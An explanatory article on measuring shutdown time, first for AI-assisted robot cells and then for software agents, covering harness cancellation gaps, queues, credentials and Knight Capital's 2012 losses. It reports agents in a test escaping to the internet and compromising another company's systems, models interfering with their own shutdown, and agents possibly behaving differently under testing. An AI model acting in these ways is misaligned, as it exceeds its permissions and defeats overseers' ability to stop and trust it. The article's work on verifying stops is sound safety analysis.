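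In the robot cell, the stop signal bypasses the network, but the safety controller and the vision computer may still share a power supply, a network cable or a motion controller, so the tester has to check that they are independent. One way is to time one series of stops with the vision computer idle, one with it overloaded and one after crashing it. If the stopping times differ between the series, the two are not independent.

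ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts such designs by the AI's role in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protective system working correctly. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety function. At level B, engineers use AI only while developing the safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by increasing how often it is needed. At level D, the AI is separated from the safety function and cannot affect it. The bin-picking network is probably at level C even with a perfectly separate stop circuit, because every wrong target it picks gives the worker another reason to press the button.

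The technical report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong to class I, while a deep network is at best in class II.

TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, should be firmer, but it was still in development in April 2026, according to Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. They found that existing machinery standards mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to other software and give little guidance on how to meet them.

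### When a network detects the person

A network used to detect people cannot be separated from the safety function. A light curtain cannot tell a worker from a driverless cart, so it stops the robot arm for both. Kurzidem and colleagues, at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich, are developing a system that would stop the arm for people and let carts pass. Three ceiling cameras watch the arm, and a network looks for people in the images. This is usage level A. If the network misses a person, no stop command is sent, and there is no starting point from which to measure shutdown time.

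The test set had 2,520 images containing 7,532 labelled people, and the network missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. Difficult cases were deliberately included, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. The target was performance level b, fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The proposed remedy is to combine nine images in a row. If the network has a 25% chance of missing the person in each image, the chance that it misses them in all nine is 0.2518<sup>9</sup>, or about 4 in a million, which is below 1 in 100,000.

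This calculation compares the chance of a miss per set of images with a limit per hour. At an illustrative ten images a second, an hour contains 4,000 sets of nine. If a person were in view throughout, the system would miss them in all nine images of a set about once every 60 hours. Not every miss would injure someone, but this rate is roughly 1,600 times the limit. On the same assumptions, the system would need sets of 15 images instead of nine to meet the limit.

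It would also need the images to be independent, as Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge, but their examples suggest that they aren't. The network had trouble detecting people behind a box they were carrying, people bending down to tie a shoe, and people in unusual clothing such as a fire protection suit. A person tying a shoe will usually still be bending down a second later, so a network that misses them in the first image will probably miss them in the next eight.

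Waiting for more images also takes time. At ten images a second, nine images take 0.9 seconds, which is longer than the half-second limit. At 30 a second, they take 0.3 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds to stop an arm whose brakes need 0.32. The typical delay would be much shorter, because the system can stop the arm as soon as any one image shows a person, but a safety calculation has to allow for the longest delay it assumes.

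As a fallback, Kurzidem and colleagues run a conventional motion detector alongside the network. It can detect a moving person the network misses, whatever they are wearing. It is less helpful when someone stands still, and it also reacts to carts, so using it to stop the arm would defeat part of the network's purpose. Their work is a development study, and they plan further rounds to reduce the errors.

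### Why testing alone cannot give very high confidence

For a detector like this, more testing is not enough if failures must be very rare, for reasons Bloomfield and Rushby explain. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the level required for the worst failures in airliners, a test would have to last around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel. The tests would also have to match real use closely. Their results apply only if the future resembles the past, and a single software update can break that assumption.

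Aircraft makers nevertheless reach such rates because they don't rely on testing alone. They also examine the design to gain confidence that it has few or no faults, which reduces the amount of testing they need. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95% confident from their analysis that a system has no faults, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as it did in a failure-free test. A test of 10,000 hours could then justify the first 100,000 hours of operation, and experience from those hours could justify the next period. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users bear more risk, but argue that the risk can be acceptable from the start.

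The prior confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They propose relying instead on a simple guard, built and checked by conventional methods, that monitors the learned component and takes over when it leaves a safe range. In the robot cell, the network might slow the arm when it detects someone far away, while a certified laser scanner stops the arm if anyone comes close. The safety calculation can then ignore the network, whose mistakes slow production instead of injuring people.

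However, the scanner stops for carts as well as people, the limitation that made the network attractive. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings, such as those in a self-driving car that has to recognise other vehicles. For these guards, they suggest several layers of different design, so that one blind spot is less likely to affect them all. This approach still requires evidence that the layers' errors don't coincide, because more than one layer may miss a person crouching motionless behind a box.

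## Whether a time limit works for software agents

A tester can confirm with instruments that a robot arm is standing still, but an AI agent that acts through software has no such end point. The agent consists of a language model and a program called a harness, which runs the model and carries out the tool calls it requests, such as sending an e-mail or changing a database record. Suppose the factory with the robot cell also uses an agent to buy parts. The agent misreads a unit and starts ordering boxes of 1,000 screws instead of single screws. The purchasing manager presses an on-screen stop button, and the specification requires the agent, like the arm, to reach a safe state within 0.5 seconds.

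The definition of shutdown time still works here, because shutdown time ends when the safe state is confirmed. For this agent, a safe state has to mean that no further orders take effect because of the agent. Ending its process can take milliseconds but doesn't produce that state.

### Where a stop command has to reach

Text generation is the easiest part to stop. The model writes its output piece by piece, and the harness can discard an unfinished command before it has any effect. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post for engineers, puts the delay at milliseconds to a few seconds for a stop flag kept in the program's own memory. The program checks the flag at each model call, so the flag doesn't stop a tool that is already running.

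*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which the tester interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work, and the process ended only after about 30 seconds. This happened in all three trials. A shutdown time measured from the interruption to the message would have been close to zero.

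*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, using small programs that logged when an action took effect. In every framework, at least one ordinary way of cancelling a run let an action take effect after the cancellation appeared complete. This usually happened because the tool ran on a separate thread (a strand of work inside a program), which kept running after the main program had stopped waiting for it. Tools written so that the framework could interrupt them stopped cleanly in three of the frameworks, so better design can avoid the fault. The tests show that late actions are possible, but not how late they are or how often they happen in practice.

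The agent may also have put jobs in a queue for another program to carry out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process exit. None of this proves that the effects have ended, because the queue had already accepted a message and a program elsewhere can still complete the task.

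Agents often start copies or sub-agents to share the work, and the stop command has to reach all of them, including any that have just started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* compares two ways for the harness to check for a stop. Checking once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can start between checks. Checking before every tool start and every new request prevents this but requires more checks.

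A copy that misses the command can keep working for as long as its credentials are valid. Access tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, last an hour by default, according to Microsoft's page on revoking a user's access. Applications that rely on these tokens keep admitting the user until the token expires. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an administrator can also disable an agent's identity, which prevents it from receiving tokens. A token the agent already holds would presumably still work until it expired. Microsoft offers instant revocation for software identities, but its *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits this to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to the company's own cloud services, so it would not block requests to a screw supplier's website.

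Stopping the agent does not cancel an order that a supplier's system has already accepted. The supplier's system may not provide a way to check whether an order sent just before the stop went through. Zhu and Wang's method for confirming a shutdown therefore includes a third possible result, "indeterminate", and never treats silence or a timeout as success. In a pass-or-fail test, an indeterminate result should count as a failure, in line with ISO/IEC's rule for controllability that uncertain states are unsafe.

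### What to measure besides halting time

A robot arm travels some distance while it brakes. The equivalent for an agent is the number of actions it completes after the stop command:

actions after the command = action rate × halting time + actions already queued or in progress

Suppose the buying agent runs as ten copies, each placing two orders a second. This assumed total of 20 orders a second equals the default limit for agents with reversible actions in *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), Microsoft's draft specification for software that supervises agents. After the stop command, nine copies run for another 0.5 seconds and place nine more orders in total. A queue holds 120 orders, which a separate program sends to suppliers over the next minute. The tenth copy misses the command and places 3,600 orders before its token expires half an hour later.

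| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time until the main process ends | 0.5 seconds |
| Share of copies halted within 0.5 seconds | 90% |
| Orders completed after the command | 3,729 |
| Time to the last external effect | 30 minutes |
| Time to reverse the orders, at one minute each | About 62 hours |

The agent passes if timing stops when the main process ends. Making the nine copies halt in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.5 would prevent about seven orders, emptying the queue would prevent 120, and halting the tenth copy would prevent almost 3,600. The share of copies halted is a poor measure on its own, because 90% of the copies halted and the remaining one still placed nearly all the late orders.

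Halting time matters once the queue is empty and every copy responds. If the factory can tolerate five unwanted orders after the command, an agent that places 20 orders a second has to halt within 0.25 seconds. Slowing the agent to five orders a second would extend the limit to one second, just as slowing the arm extends the arm's limit. The maker can therefore derive a time limit for an agent much as for the arm, using the number of actions the factory can tolerate instead of the time before the arm reaches a hand.

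The count needs a clear definition of a completed action. Khan treats an action as completed once the tool can no longer withdraw it on its own, for instance when it has handed over an e-mail for delivery. The tester should count at the supplier's end, or at a gateway that all orders pass through, because the main process's log may not include orders from a lost copy.

Time to reverse is the hardest of these measures to limit, because some actions cannot be reversed. Microsoft's draft gives each action an undo window of between zero and 24 hours. Requiring a person's approval beforehand is the obvious safeguard for actions that cannot be undone, but it can fail. Five of the six frameworks Khan tested can pause for approval before an action, and in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. In Khan's tests of unmodified frameworks with real models, this happened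 in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not happen in more natural test tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading software. The software was a conventional order-routing program, not an AI agent, but it too acted quickly through other organisations' systems. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

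A technician installing new code on Knight's eight order-routing servers had missed one. When trading opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated old code on that server. The old code no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, the system responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of orders to the market, which resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

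Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss comes to about $170,000 a second. At that rate, a half-second halt would account for about $85,000, and a ten-second halt would take less than half a percent of the total time. Knight spent far longer recognising the fault and working out what to switch off.

Knight's system began e-mailing staff about the error an hour and a half or so before the market opened. It sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but the company had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly trace it because the account combined positions from several sources. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code on those as well. The SEC found that Knight's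 technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

An automatic trigger would probably have helped more than a faster switch. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a stop linked to that limit could have acted within seconds. Stopping the orders did not remove the harm. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. Its $460 million loss came from these positions.

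Recognition can take even longer when the agents and the damage are in different organisations. In July 2026, according to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An instant off switch at OpenAI would have been little use until someone there knew its agents were responsible.

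### Published limits and measurements

Few publications specify how fast an agent must stop, and even fewer measure it. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* notes that kill switches have no overarching design standard. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets one of the clearest limits, calling for a manual kill switch that terminates an agent in less than one second. It also calls for a way to end all of an agent's sessions and to undo its actions where possible, but it sets no time limit for either. A purchasing agent whose process ended after 0.9 seconds would therefore meet the limit even if its orders kept reaching suppliers for an hour.

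Microsoft's draft specification has a default timeout of five seconds for the routine that terminates an agent. The supervising software stops waiting after that time, so the timeout doesn't guarantee that the agent stops. Under the default rates, an agent with permission for irreversible actions can make 50 requests a second after an initial burst of 100, or up to 350 requests in those five seconds. If the routine times out or fails, the draft requires the result to show that the agent did not terminate. But it also requires the agent to be removed from the kill switch's register after every attempt, even if the attempt fails, so a second attempt would presumably fail unless the agent had been registered again.

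Researchers have mostly measured whether agents stop, not how quickly. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) scores whether web agents halt when they read a text meant to stop them. It also tests each text on 250 harmless tasks, because a text that halted every agent would block legitimate ones too. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) comes closer to a measure a specification could use. After an agent runs its first or second command in a server health check, it receives an instruction to halt, and the experiment counts how many more commands it runs. For the buying agent, the equivalent would be the number of new orders it starts after the stop command, although this would leave out the queue.

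### Whether the system can affect its own stop

In both of those experiments, the agent receives the halt as text, so the halt works only if the agent complies. It might not, since Perez reports that AI models in some controlled experiments interfered with their own shutdown.

Any timing test assumes that the system has no influence over the stop. The robot arm's maker can support this assumption by keeping the vision network out of the stop circuit, but a software agent may have access to the machines, accounts and settings that its stop depends on. Running more trials does not solve this problem, because an agent that can affect the result may behave differently in testing than in use.

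The assumption therefore needs its own evidence. The maker could list everything the stop command passes through and show that the agent's accounts have no permission to change any of it. The tester could then freeze the agent and check that the stop command still works without any response from it. Both checks need repeating whenever someone gives the agent a new tool or permission, even if the stopping times haven't changed.

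### The case for an external cut-off

An external cut-off that the agent cannot reach would make this evidence much easier to provide. NVIDIA (2026) says its Sentry product contains threats from an isolated hardware layer "in milliseconds". A buyer would still need to know when the timing starts and what counts as contained. Khan built a software gate that must approve every action before it takes effect. The gate blocked all the violations found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change an agent made. If the agent has no other route to the outside world, it is meaningful to test how long the gate takes to close, and a half-second limit looks easy to meet.

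That condition is hard to meet. Khan's guarantee covers only actions that pass through the gate, but programs can also affect one another through shared files or memory, which need separate restrictions. Perez makes a similar point about whole organisations. An agent's work may be spread over models, cloud services and other companies' systems, so stopping it at one point can leave it running at another. He proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where someone could halt it.

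An external cut-off also can't recall an order that a supplier has already accepted, and it may interrupt work at a bad moment. If it stops the agent between ordering steel and booking the delivery, someone has to finish or cancel the purchase by hand. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a run that someone killed during start-up. Its command kept running, and its lock, a marker that keeps other programs from using the same resource, stayed in place.

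Shutting down a whole program can also stop work that is still authorised. Zhu and Wang consider a program working on two tasks at once, only one of which has lost its authorisation. Leaving the program running could let the cancelled task continue. In their solution, each receiving system rejects new actions under the old authorisation, while work under a separate, valid authorisation continues. This gave the expected result in all 17 test scenarios, but none involved a real outside provider, and the solution requires every receiving system to cooperate.

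Without that kind of selective stop, the purchasing manager may have to choose between letting the orders continue and halting every agent in the factory, including the one that schedules deliveries to customers. At 20 orders a second, each minute the manager takes to decide adds 1,200 orders.
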